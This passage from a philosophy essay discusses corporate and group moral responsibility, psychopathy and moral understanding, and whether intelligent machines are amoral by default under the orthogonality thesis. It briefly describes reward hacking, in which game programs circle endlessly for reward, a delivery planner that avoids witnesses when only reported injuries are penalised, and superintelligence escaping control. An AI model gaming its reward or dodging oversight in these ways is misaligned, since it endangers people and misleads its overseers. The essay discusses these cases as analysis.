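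French's argument doesn't extend to every group. After the Second World War, many people spoke of the German people's responsibility for Nazi atrocities. On French's account, the German state is a much better candidate for that responsibility, because a state has offices and rules about whose signature binds it, and a people has neither.

The account fits less well with the way organisations often go wrong. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Companies do not usually have an official procedure for approving fraud, so if a few engineers and managers quietly arranged the cheating, it might not count as Volkswagen's act under the rules. French could say that a company's unwritten habits are also part of its decision structure, but that would make it harder to tell what the company did from what a clique inside it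 did.

Even where the rules clearly apply, they show at most that a company acts intentionally. A wolf stalking an elk also acts intentionally, so a further argument is needed to show that a company is a moral person.

### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, gave a different reason for thinking that a group can have a view of its own. They began with a puzzle that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges vote as follows.

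| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. Two of the three judges think there was a valid contract, two think the defendant broke it, and two think the defendant is not liable. The court could let the votes on the first two questions settle the third, and find the defendant liable although two judges disagree. Or it could find the defendant not liable and, to stay consistent, reject one of the two premises that most of the judges accept. Either way, the court has to hold at least one view that most of its members reject.

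A group can hold a view that none of its members shares. List and Pettit describe a worker-owned company that must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The workers agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of the three workers says yes to two of these questions and no to the third, so all three oppose the purchase. But each worker says no to a different question, so every question gets a yes by two votes to one. If the company reasons from these majority answers, it buys the guard even though every owner thinks it shouldn't.

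A different voting rule would not help if it still gave every judge equal weight and treated every proposition alike. "The contract was valid", "the defendant broke it" and "the defendant is not liable" have two votes each, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the court accepts none, it must find the defendant liable, because it has to decide the case, while refusing to find that there was a valid contract to break. List and Pettit prove more generally that, for groups of two or more, no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgments if it allows members any consistent combination of views, gives them equal weight and treats every proposition alike.

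Groups that last for years face the same problem over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes bear on the answer. The party can go against what most members want in September or revise its earlier decisions, but it can't vote on each question separately and expect the results to be consistent.

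This shows that a group's opinion on a question can differ from what most of its members think about it, but not that the group has a mind. The judges' votes on all the questions, together with the court's rule, still determine what the court finds. A spreadsheet could apply the same rule and print "liable" when two judges disagree, and nobody would say it had a view about contracts.

### Is talk of group intentions only a metaphor?

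Christian List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that if we cannot explain how something behaves without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. People believe in gravity for the same reason. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. So we have a provisional reason to think that firms and states are agents. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. Workers on strike are not a group agent either, even though they act together.

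This handles Volkswagen better than French's account does, because it depends on how the organisation behaves and not on its official chart. But a critic can accept that economists find it convenient to treat firms as agents and still doubt that it is necessary. A sufficiently detailed description of managers, incentives and habits might explain the same behaviour, though at much greater length. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals align their intentions.

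### What would make a group open to blame

Like the wolf, a group agent might act without being a moral agent. List, drawing on earlier work with Pettit, gives three conditions for being fit to bear responsibility. The agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. It must have the information those judgments require, or reasonable access to it. And it must have enough control to choose between its options.

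List thinks that animals fail the first condition, while a well-organised company can meet all three. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees, and can change a policy because someone has persuaded them that it is unfair. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit calls agents of this kind "conversable", meaning roughly that others can reason with them. He argues that conversable agents are fit to bear responsibility, and that corporations are therefore fit to bear it because they are conversable.

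The railway company seems to qualify as a moral agent. It knew about the loose step, had the money to repair it, and presumably had some way of considering whether passengers' safety mattered more than the saving. People who call such a company amoral usually mean that it is indifferent to everything but profit. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may be closer to the economist's self-interested rational agent than any human being. But if the company can make moral judgments, its indifference makes it immoral, like the man who shoved the woman on the steps.

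One problem with these conditions is that a company could apparently make itself less blameworthy by closing its ethics committee and ignoring its post, since it would then be less capable of moral judgment. Part of the answer is that the people who closed the committee would be to blame for doing so. List adds that regulators should let powerful organisations operate only if they have the structures that make them fit to bear responsibility. List and Pettit have also defended holding groups responsible partly to develop their capacity to bear responsibility, much as people use "ought" to train Haksar's two-year-old.

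### Scapegoats and guilty feelings

Many people dislike the idea of corporate guilt because it seems to let the guilty individuals escape blame. Managers can say "the company" did it, and a fine may harm shareholders and employees who knew nothing about the wrongdoing.

The opposite can also happen, as it did after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was extremely careless about safety, but the courts concentrated on individuals and did not treat the company as a responsible agent. No individual bore legal responsibility on anything like the scale of the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) uses the possibility of such shortfalls in responsibility to support corporate civil and even criminal liability.

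List argues that holding a company responsible does not excuse the people involved. People remain responsible for what a group does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it as directors or owners, or designed the organisation that did it. A clerk who processed a form without knowing what it was for may have helped to cause the result without being responsible for it. This seems right in principle, but in practice it depends on prosecutors and the public having the patience to pursue both the company and the individuals. When a company agrees to pay a large fine, they have a reason to stop.

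The objection that a company cannot feel guilt is harder to meet. People who blame a wrongdoer often want the wrongdoer to feel guilty, and a company, as distinct from its members, cannot feel anything. List replies that responsibility requires only the three capacities above, not phenomenal consciousness. List thinks consciousness is necessary for mattering morally for one's own sake, so a company could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Haksar would allow this only in the weak sense of moral agency. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that companies can have something that plays the same role as guilt. A company may acknowledge a wrong, compensate the victims and change how it operates, and keep doing these things because it did wrong and not only because of the publicity.

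Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility help to show how much of the objection survives. The railway company's record of putting off repairs reveals something like a character, so it arguably qualifies for attributability. It also qualifies for answerability, because the woman can reasonably ask it to justify the delay. Accountability is harder to settle. A complaints department can take up her point of view in the sense of letting it count in the next decision. Whether that is enough depends on whether her anger is a demand for better treatment or for remorse, which only the company's staff can feel.

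### Organisations as a kind of artificial intelligence

Companies matter to the debate about machines because they are the one case in which people already blame something that is not a living creature. List argues that companies and intelligent machines are closely alike. List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on its surroundings accordingly. Neurons, electronics, or an organisation's offices and rules can all realise these states. List therefore suggests that a group agent is an artificial intelligence whose hardware is social. If so, corporate responsibility is already a case of AI responsibility, and being made of silicon cannot in itself disqualify a machine from being responsible.

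List claimed that nothing in the conditions for responsibility rules machines out, but not that the AI systems of 2021 met those conditions. Other philosophers have also taken an interest in the parallel. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, included a keynote by Hess on organisational structure as AI technology.

In one respect, machines look more independent of people than companies do. A company cannot act unless some of its members act, which is why List and Pettit needed a theorem to show that its judgments are not simply those of its members. The people who design an AI system influence what it does, but their attitudes do not make up its attitudes. List compares these designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

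The comparison with parents can be challenged, since parents do not choose a child's goals the way engineers may choose a machine's. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued in 2019 that a robot with this kind of history would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, even if it had every other capacity of a moral agent. They also deny that groups are morally responsible. The parallel between companies and machines therefore gives anyone who is sure that companies can be guilty a reason to take guilty machines seriously, but it also gives anyone who is sure that machines cannot be guilty a reason to doubt that companies can.

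Semler points out a difference that affects the parallel more directly, which is that a company's members are conscious even though the company as a group is not. Someone who thinks that moral agency requires consciousness can therefore say that the members supply it. When a complaint about the loose step reaches the railway company, a person reads it and understands why a broken wrist is a reason to fix the step. In the court, no majority of judges believed that the defendant was liable, but every judge understood what a contract is.

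List replies to this objection that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole can respond to moral reasons, however it does so. A machine would just need a different mechanism. That is a fair answer to the claim that a machine could not possibly be conversable, but it gives little positive reason to think that one could be, because every company that has answered a moral complaint has done so through people who could answer it themselves. Even if the corporate case shows that a moral agent need not be conscious as a whole, it does not show that a moral agent could have no conscious parts.

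In 1985 the philosopher Patricia Werhane imagined Robotron, a company run entirely by robots and computers. It has everything that French's decision structure requires. Werhane used it to argue that having intentions may be necessary for being a moral person but cannot be sufficient. Anyone who agrees about Robotron and still blames Volkswagen must think that Volkswagen's employees contribute something besides carrying out procedures. That might be their capacity to feel, or only their understanding of what they are doing, which a machine could perhaps have without feeling anything. Semler's case for moral agents without consciousness takes the capacities that moral agency requires one at a time, and does not rely on companies.

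## Can an intelligent being understand morality and not care about it?

The indifferent man who shoved the woman on the station steps counts as immoral only if he understood that shoving her was wrong. If nobody could understand that an act is wrong without feeling at least some reluctance to do it, a completely indifferent person would lack that understanding and be incapable of morality, like the infant.

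Philosophers have mostly argued about this using an imaginary character, the amoralist, who knows what other people call wrong and is unmoved by it. Psychologists have studied psychopaths, the nearest real case.

### Williams's amoralist

The best-known description of the amoralist is in *The amoralist*, a chapter of Bernard Williams's 1972 book *Morality* (Williams, 1993 edition). The chapter opens with the question "Why should I do anything?" Williams thinks someone who asks this in despair needs "help, or hope, not reasonings". The amoralist asks it in defiance. He has plenty of things he wants to do, and he wants to know why there is anything he *ought* to do.

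Pomona College's *Amoralism and Subjectivism* (2022), a set of course notes on the book, then lists what Williams thinks this man must give up to stay outside morality. He can't think of acts as permitted or forbidden. If somebody cheats him, he may be furious and take revenge, but he can't resent it as something they had no right to do. He also can't think of himself as a finer person than the timid people who obey the rules, because such claims, Williams believes, ultimately rest on ideas about what people in general need. And he can't do something for another person for the reason that they need it.

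The last restriction is the hardest for the amoralist to keep. Suppose he looks after his sick mother because she needs him. He then already has the idea of acting on someone else's need, and he differs from a moral person mainly in how few people he applies it to. Williams thought that such a man was capricious but not vastly different psychologically from everyone else. Making him moral would require extending his sympathy and imagination, which an argument would not do.

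The amoralist could reply, without contradiction, that he helps his mother because she is *his* mother, and strangers are not. But if he also minds her pain because of what it is like for her, he has to explain why the same pain doesn't matter when a stranger feels it. His position is unstable, and the only stable amoralist is one who cares about nobody, whom Williams identified with the psychopath.

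### Judging without caring

Williams's amoralist avoids moral thoughts. A more puzzling character sincerely believes that lying is wrong, but the belief gives him no inclination to tell the truth. Motivational internalists hold that such a person is impossible, because a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation, though perhaps not enough to act on. Externalists hold that most people happen to want to do what they think is right, but that someone could have the belief without the desire.

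David Brink defended externalism in 1989 by arguing that we can imagine an amoralist, someone who agrees that an act is wrong and then asks why he should care. The question seems to make sense. If internalism were true simply because of what "wrong" means, the question should sound as confused as asking whether a bachelor's wife is at home. Brink didn't think this made moral motivation rare or fragile. If sympathy is as deep a part of human nature as David Hume believed, nearly everyone will have some desire to act morally.

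Internalists usually answer that the amoralist makes no moral judgments and uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Michael Smith (not the Smith who defends answerability) supported this answer in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* by imagining a person blind from birth who uses a device to apply colour words correctly. It is far from obvious that this person has the concept of red. In the same way, flawless use of "wrong" might not show that the amoralist has the concept of wrongness.

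Brink complains that this reply does not take the amoralist seriously enough. James Lenman responds that Brink begs the question, since the amoralist is conceivable only if externalism is true. That is fair, but an internalist who declares the amoralist inconceivable also begs the question, by assuming internalism.

Smith's main argument starts from how motivation changes with moral judgment, and does not depend on what we can imagine. *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* gives the example of a local charity. If you persuade a friend that she ought to give it some money, she will usually become somewhat motivated to give, and if you later persuade her that the charity wastes its funds, the motivation will usually fade. Smith thinks that motivation reliably follows judgment in this way in good and strong-willed people. Internalists can explain this directly. Externalists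 have to add a further desire, most obviously a standing desire to do whatever is right, so that your friend wants to help the charity only because helping is right. Smith objects that good people care about their friends, or about people in need, for their own sake, and he calls it a fetish to care only about doing the right thing.

Strandberg's *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* defends externalists by examining several other accounts of moral motivation that could explain the same pattern. It also isn't clear that a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is a fetish. A juror who doesn't yet know which verdict would be just can still want very much to reach it. Smith has shown that internalists can explain the pattern neatly, but he hasn't ruled out an externalist explanation.

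Smith's own internalism is fairly mild. He holds that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. On this view, a severely depressed woman may know that she ought to ring her sister but have no motivation to do so. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) revises much of the 1994 book but keeps the necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation.

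If strict internalism is true, nobody can know that an act is wrong and be completely indifferent. On Smith's version, someone can, but only if they are being irrational. On Brink's view, a being could be perfectly clear-headed, know what is wrong and not care. Greater intelligence would not change that, which fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

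### Do psychopaths know that harming people is wrong?

Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that involves antisocial behaviour, shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. Psychopaths are not especially sadistic, though films suggest they are. They can generally say what the rules are, but it is disputed whether they understand why some of those rules are moral ones.

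The usual test of moral understanding, which comes from research on children, is whether someone can tell moral rules from conventions. From about the age of three, children say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Semler ties this ability to having moral concepts.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave the test to a small group of psychopaths. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as psychiatric hospital patients whom the law classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. They did not reliably tell the two kinds of rule apart. Blair's explanation was that people who do not empathise with victims never learn that a victim's suffering makes an act wrong whether or not anyone permits it.

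However, Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the patients tended to say that breaking *any* rule was unacceptable, whoever allowed it. Someone who sees every rule as a mere convention would make the opposite mistake and say that hitting is fine when the authorities allow it. Blair suggested that the patients were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release, but their answers would also fit people who think that all rules are moral.

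Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, compared 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy with healthy people outside prison. To remove the incentive to look good by calling everything wrong, they told participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong whether or not a rule forbade them. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

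Levy thinks this conclusion is too quick. He argues that the new instructions changed the question from what participants themselves thought wrong to what they expected most people to think wrong. An anthropologist could answer the second question about a community whose morality she rejects. Knowing that exactly half the acts belonged in each group also made the sorting easier. Intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the answers. Participants who scored higher on the emotional component of psychopathy did perform worse, as Blair's theory would predict. Levy concludes that psychopaths may have learned how other people use the word "wrong" without believing the judgments themselves, which would make them very like the amoralist who speaks in inverted commas.

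The test itself is flawed, because an adult could fail it and still have moral concepts. A boxer can give permission to be punched, yet the rule against punching people is surely a moral one. And people who believe that morality consists of God's commands think that it depends on an authority.

Later researchers have tried to separate people's own moral views from their beliefs about what others think. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study of American online workers with different levels of psychopathy. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected answers only by distorting people's grasp of social norms, its effect should have been the same for both questions. The results suggested that it affected answers through both a weaker grasp of those norms and different personal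 standards.

Other results are hard to reconcile. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with high levels of these traits differ from others in what they would do, but not in what they think is right. That finding supports externalism, although internalists can again ask whether the judgments were sincere. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, which used samples from the general public, found that psychopathy affected some judgments when researchers asked about emotional distress and physical harm separately. According to that paper, standard dilemmas test abstract principles and can miss such differences.

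### Feeling with others and knowing what they feel

If psychopaths do lack moral understanding, their lack of empathy may not be the reason, though it seems the obvious one. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, compared them with autistic people, whom researchers had also described as lacking empathy but who do not seem to share the psychopath's amoralism. According to Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, Kennett attributed the difference to "reverence for reason", a concern to work out what one ought to do and to do it because one ought to. This favours Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's, which starts from sympathy.

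One of Kennett's examples comes from Jim Sinclair, who is autistic and described being with a person who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but did not know what. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees in this an explicit concern to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Smith calls almost exactly this motive a fetish, but in Sinclair's case it looks admirable. Bollard objects that we can't tell Sinclair's motive from the story. Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, to do what people normally do, or simply to comfort someone.

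Aaltola (2014), in *Affective empathy as core moral agency*, disputes Kennett's comparison of autistic people with psychopaths because it doesn't separate affective empathy, or feeling with others, from cognitive empathy, or only knowing what they feel. Aaltola argues that affective empathy is the baseline of moral agency, to which reason and other abilities add further levels. Psychopaths lack affective empathy, however well they understand what others feel. Blair (2005) also found in the research that autistic people have more difficulty with cognitive empathy, and psychopaths with a form of emotional empathy. If the two groups lack different kinds of empathy, Kennett cannot use one group to show that empathy is irrelevant to the other.

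Bollard collects evidence for this contrast. In one study, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who noticed reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children. In another study, autistic adults had trouble judging people's feelings from photographs, but reacted much as others did once someone told them what the people were feeling. Psychopaths show roughly the reverse. A group of 25 psychopaths did as well as 25 other people at working out what characters in a story were thinking. But psychopaths' bodies react unusually weakly to distressed faces and voices.

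A more recent study, *Feeling, Caring, Knowing Revisited* (Brazil, Kurganov and colleagues, 2024), complicates Aaltola's view. It divided empathy into feeling what others feel, knowing what they feel and caring about them. Psychopathic traits were associated with less caring and autistic traits with less knowing, but neither had a distinctive link with feeling what others feel. A person may share someone's distress and want only their own relief, like a rat that opens a door to end its own distress. Psychopaths may lack concern for others more than shared feeling. Aaltola could perhaps accept this by counting concern as part of affective empathy, but the term would then cover two things, and a person can have one without the other.

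*Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), an essay by an autistic author, questions philosophers' routine claim that autistic people lack moral empathy. It also suggests that non-autistic people have a limited ability to empathise with autistic people, and that this diminishes their own moral agency in dealing with them. Some of the evidence on autistic people's empathy is indeed one-sided. Bollard, for example, mentions that the autistic scientist Temple Grandin failed to notice that a visitor, the neurologist Oliver Sacks, was tired and thirsty after a long journey, but this tests only her empathy and not his.

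If the criticism is right, it weakens Kennett's argument more than Aaltola's. Kennett's example depends on autistic people being moral agents who lack empathy, so it fails if they have as much empathy as anyone else. The criticism would not refute Aaltola's claim about psychopaths, or the stronger claim in Véliz's *Moral zombies* (2021) that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain.

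### A bad moral agent, or no moral agent?

Suppose a psychopath charms an elderly widow and steals her savings. He may understand that he is wronging her and not care, in which case he is a moral agent and is immoral, like the man on the steps. Or he may understand her feelings and the law against theft but be unable to see her ruin as a reason not to take the money. He would then be incapable of morality in this respect, however clever he was. The police could still stop him and a court could lock him up, but moral condemnation would be largely out of place.

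Levy argues for something close to the second reading. Suppose a psychopath in a slave-owning society breaks its rules by failing to help hunt down an escaped slave. He is not responding to the wrongness of slavery, so we learn little about him morally from his act. But he also sees a genuine moral rule as just another rule that other people happen to care about. Levy concludes that when he breaks it, we also learn less about him than we would about someone who understood it.

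Levy's other argument concerns mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. Many psychopaths seem to be bad at it. One prisoner said he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these jobs. Levy suggests that a person with no real long-term plans may not grasp that other people have them. If so, he can intend to hurt the widow but not, in the full sense, to wreck the life she had planned. This argument wouldn't excuse the more successful psychopaths who pursue their own plans over many years.

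Philosophers on the other side say that the psychopath deserves blame for his utter disregard for the widow, whatever its cause. But a dog that chews up her banknotes has no regard for her either. To avoid blaming the dog, these philosophers must explain what the psychopath understands that the dog does not. Part of the answer is that he is skilled at reading people, so he knows that she does not consent and that she will be distressed.

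Even then, he might know that she does not consent without seeing this as a reason to stop, or he might see the reason and be unmoved. Most of the experiments do not distinguish these possibilities, because they mainly measure whether people know the rules. It would help more to ask psychopaths for their own views when they had nothing to gain by lying. Levy predicts that they would then deny that some moral rules bind them at all. Researchers could also describe unfamiliar schemes, for which there is no well-known rule to repeat, and ask what is wrong with them and why. Someone who understood why fraud is wrong should do this better than someone who had only learned which acts people condemn. Given Williams's restrictions, researchers could also look for complaints of unfairness. A psychopath who complains that a judge treated him *unfairly*, and means more than that he dislikes the sentence,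 is already thinking in moral terms.

Even very good evidence of this kind might not satisfy everyone. If a psychopath said, with evident sincerity, "I know it's wrong, but that's nothing to me," Brink could take him at his word, while Smith would doubt that he had made a moral judgment. The answer may also differ between psychopaths. Levy allows that psychopathy may be a matter of degree, and thinks that blame should then vary with how much each person can understand.

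## Are artificial systems amoral by default?

Psychopaths are rare. Most children grow up caring at least a little about other people, without anyone having to engineer it. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect the opposite of machines, and think a machine would care about nobody unless its makers took the trouble to change that. Their argument usually runs as follows:

1. Human beings have moral concerns because of a particular history. Their ancestors evolved in groups whose members needed one another, and other people brought them up.
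2. A machine does not share that history.
3. Intelligence alone does not supply moral goals.
4. So a machine lacks moral goals unless someone puts them in.

In a 2025 essay on the online forum LessWrong, a writer using the name A. Nobody argues that amorality is "the most likely outcome" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The writer reasons that empathy, guilt and a sense of fairness helped early humans to cooperate and survive, but expects AGI to face no similar pressure to develop these traits. Developers will optimise it for particular tasks instead.

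The points about history prove little by themselves. People's ability to do arithmetic also has an evolutionary and social history, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic without one. A machine might likewise acquire morality in some other way, most obviously through intelligence.

Many people seem to assume that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine studies with 3,895 participants in all. In two of them, people rated an AI before and after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly increased its intelligence. They rated it as more moral afterwards, and also as more dangerous.

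Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against picturing machines as human-like. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably be more like us than a machine has to be, because it would have evolved and might therefore care about food, injury or its young. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thinks this machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

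Bostrom generalises from such cases to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

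According to the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent machine could lack moral goals. The claim that machines are amoral by default is stronger, because it means that they would lack such goals, at least if nobody intervened. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend the weaker claim and then rely on the stronger one.

### A delivery that saves two minutes

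Suppose a company's program plans routes for delivery robots and scores each plan only by how many minutes it takes. The program picks a 10-minute plan in which the robot will knock down and injure a pedestrian over a 12-minute plan that hurts nobody.

The designers can change this by adding a penalty, measured in minutes, for injuries. A plan's score is then its duration plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of an injury, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest score.

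| Penalty for an injury | Fast plan, injury certain | Fast plan, 1% chance of injury | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 60 minutes | 70 | 10.6 | 12 |
| 1,000 minutes | 1,010 | 20 | 12 |

If the faster plan saves two minutes and is certain to injure someone, any penalty above two minutes makes the program choose the safe plan, but if the chance of injury is only 1 per cent, the penalty has to be above 200 minutes. If a designer chooses 60 minutes because that seems severe, the program will reject plans that are certain to injure someone but regularly accept a 1 per cent risk of injury to save two minutes.

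The original program gives the pedestrian's injury no weight, for or against, when it compares plans. If roadworks made the dangerous route take 13 minutes, the program would select the safe 12-minute route, and she would be unhurt only because of the roadworks. The program is not malicious, because a malicious one would accept a delay in order to hurt someone, and would select a 14-minute plan that injures her over the safe 12-minute one.

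Making the delivery program more intelligent would not help the pedestrian. In the 2006 lecture *Ethics for Machines*, Hall described a simplified machine with two parts: a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and a utility function, which scores the predictions. Experience can correct the world model when predictions turn out false, but it can't correct the utility function in the same way, because the machine can only judge what is good by using the utility function it already has. The delivery program might learn to predict the pedestrian's injuries exactly and still take the 10-minute route. Hall thought this two-part design was too simple to describe real minds, and wanted to find a way for machines to grow morally as children do.

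A. Nobody is sceptical that adding moral constraints would work for long, because a very intelligent machine would find ways round whatever made it less efficient. This seems wrong for the delivery program. The penalty is part of the score the program minimises, so it has no more reason to evade the penalty than to evade the minutes. The danger is that the designers will penalise the wrong thing. If the penalty applies only to *reported* injuries, the program may choose a street with no witnesses.

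The essay also argues that competition will favour machines without scruples, because scruples slow them down. That will sometimes be true, but a delivery company whose robots run people over will lose customers and pay damages, so it has a commercial reason to add the penalty. The essay itself traces human morality to the advantage that cooperation gave our ancestors. Competition evidently doesn't always reward ruthlessness, and much depends on whether those who cause harm suffer the consequences.

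### What it would take for intelligence to rule out bad goals

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower form of Bostrom's thesis. He argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complicated and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues this partly by working out what someone who disagreed would have to believe.

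Armstrong argues that an intelligent machine could have any goal, even one such as covering the Earth in paperclips. If some goal were impossible for such a machine, a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. A society that pursued the goal itself would also have to fail. Armstrong finds this hard to reconcile with what we know of human nature, and he seems right.

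He also imagines an "oracle", a machine that only answers questions but is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Someone could connect the oracle to an ordinary program designed to maximise paperclips. The program would query the oracle for whichever of its possible actions would produce the most paperclips, and then take it. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must therefore think either that nobody could build the oracle or that nobody could connect it to the program.

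Armstrong repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The joke works because a computer can get better at chess without learning anything about hunger, but it works less well for a machine that has to learn about people to do its job.

Armstrong expects the first human-level machines to come from particular teams using particular methods, probably aimed at a small range of goals. For designers, he says, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. It does not establish which goals the usual methods produce.

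### Does learning about people teach a machine to care about them?

Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that moral learning and general learning may have a common root. An infant depends on adults, so it has to learn to predict them. To do this well, it must represent their goals and beliefs as different from its own, a skill that moral judgment also requires. It must also trust people before it has any evidence that they deserve it, because otherwise it would never learn a language.

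Children seem to learn about right and wrong in much the same way, without much instruction. In their second year, they try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, with no promise of a reward. At three or four, they resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. Railton mentions that chimpanzees at the age of two are said to be about as good as human children at solving problems alone. Humans later do better largely because they work together and share what they gain.

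Railton found some informal evidence among his students that adults' moral judgments also draw on a general understanding of people. He asked them about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one version, you can stop it by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die. Between 60 and 70 per cent said you should not. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander will see the signal, step into the trolley's path and die. Between 70 and 90 per cent said you should wave, although in both versions one person dies and five are saved. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning to the man, but not for waving to the workers. Railton's explanation is that people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it.

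Railton argues that if moral and general learning are entangled in this way, sensitivity to moral considerations could be a "deep feature" of highly intelligent machines, and removing it would damage their other abilities. He points out that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing what will go badly for them. He accepts that some manipulative people are clever and successful, but they exploit a community that other people sustain, and a group made up entirely of them would be bad at finding things out.

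This account is plausible for human beings, but it applies less clearly to a machine that can copy itself or learn a game by playing against itself, because such a machine does not need strangers as an infant does. A machine might also cooperate only as a means to its goal. Armstrong expects that a machine skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating when doing so no longer served that goal.

Dung (2024) replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the entanglement argument misreads the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals and does not concern moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world while its only final goal is to make paperclips. It would be able to work out what it ought to do, but would have no motive to do it.

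That is a good answer to anyone who infers good goals from good moral reasoning. But Railton uses "moral sensitivity" to mean both noticing what is morally relevant and responding appropriately, which is more than reasoning. Dung says that a successful objection would have to show that a machine cannot acquire certain abilities without certain goals. Railton's infant, which must be trusting and curious to learn at all, is roughly such an example. Still, trust and curiosity fall well short of concern for an injured pedestrian. Railton gives a reason to expect some social dispositions to come with intelligence, at least in creatures that learn from one another, but no reason to expect the moral ones to.

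Dung also has some evidence from engineering. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and its designers set the rule for what earns reward. They can choose almost any rule, however pointless, and train a program to satisfy it very well. Some game-playing programs have gone round in circles indefinitely because that earned more reward than playing properly. Dung leaves open whether every such rule could also produce a machine able to handle the full range of real-world tasks. If only some rules could, general ability would limit the possible goals.

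### Could a machine think better of its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) ask why a superintelligence would not reflect on what it wants and change its mind, as people sometimes do. They are criticising the familiar argument that superintelligence threatens human survival because superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would escape our control, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think "intelligence" is used in two senses in this argument.

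When people say that a superintelligence would escape our control, they mean general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. This includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning is not the point and let the child win. When people say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense of "intelligence", but argue that the conclusion then doesn't follow.

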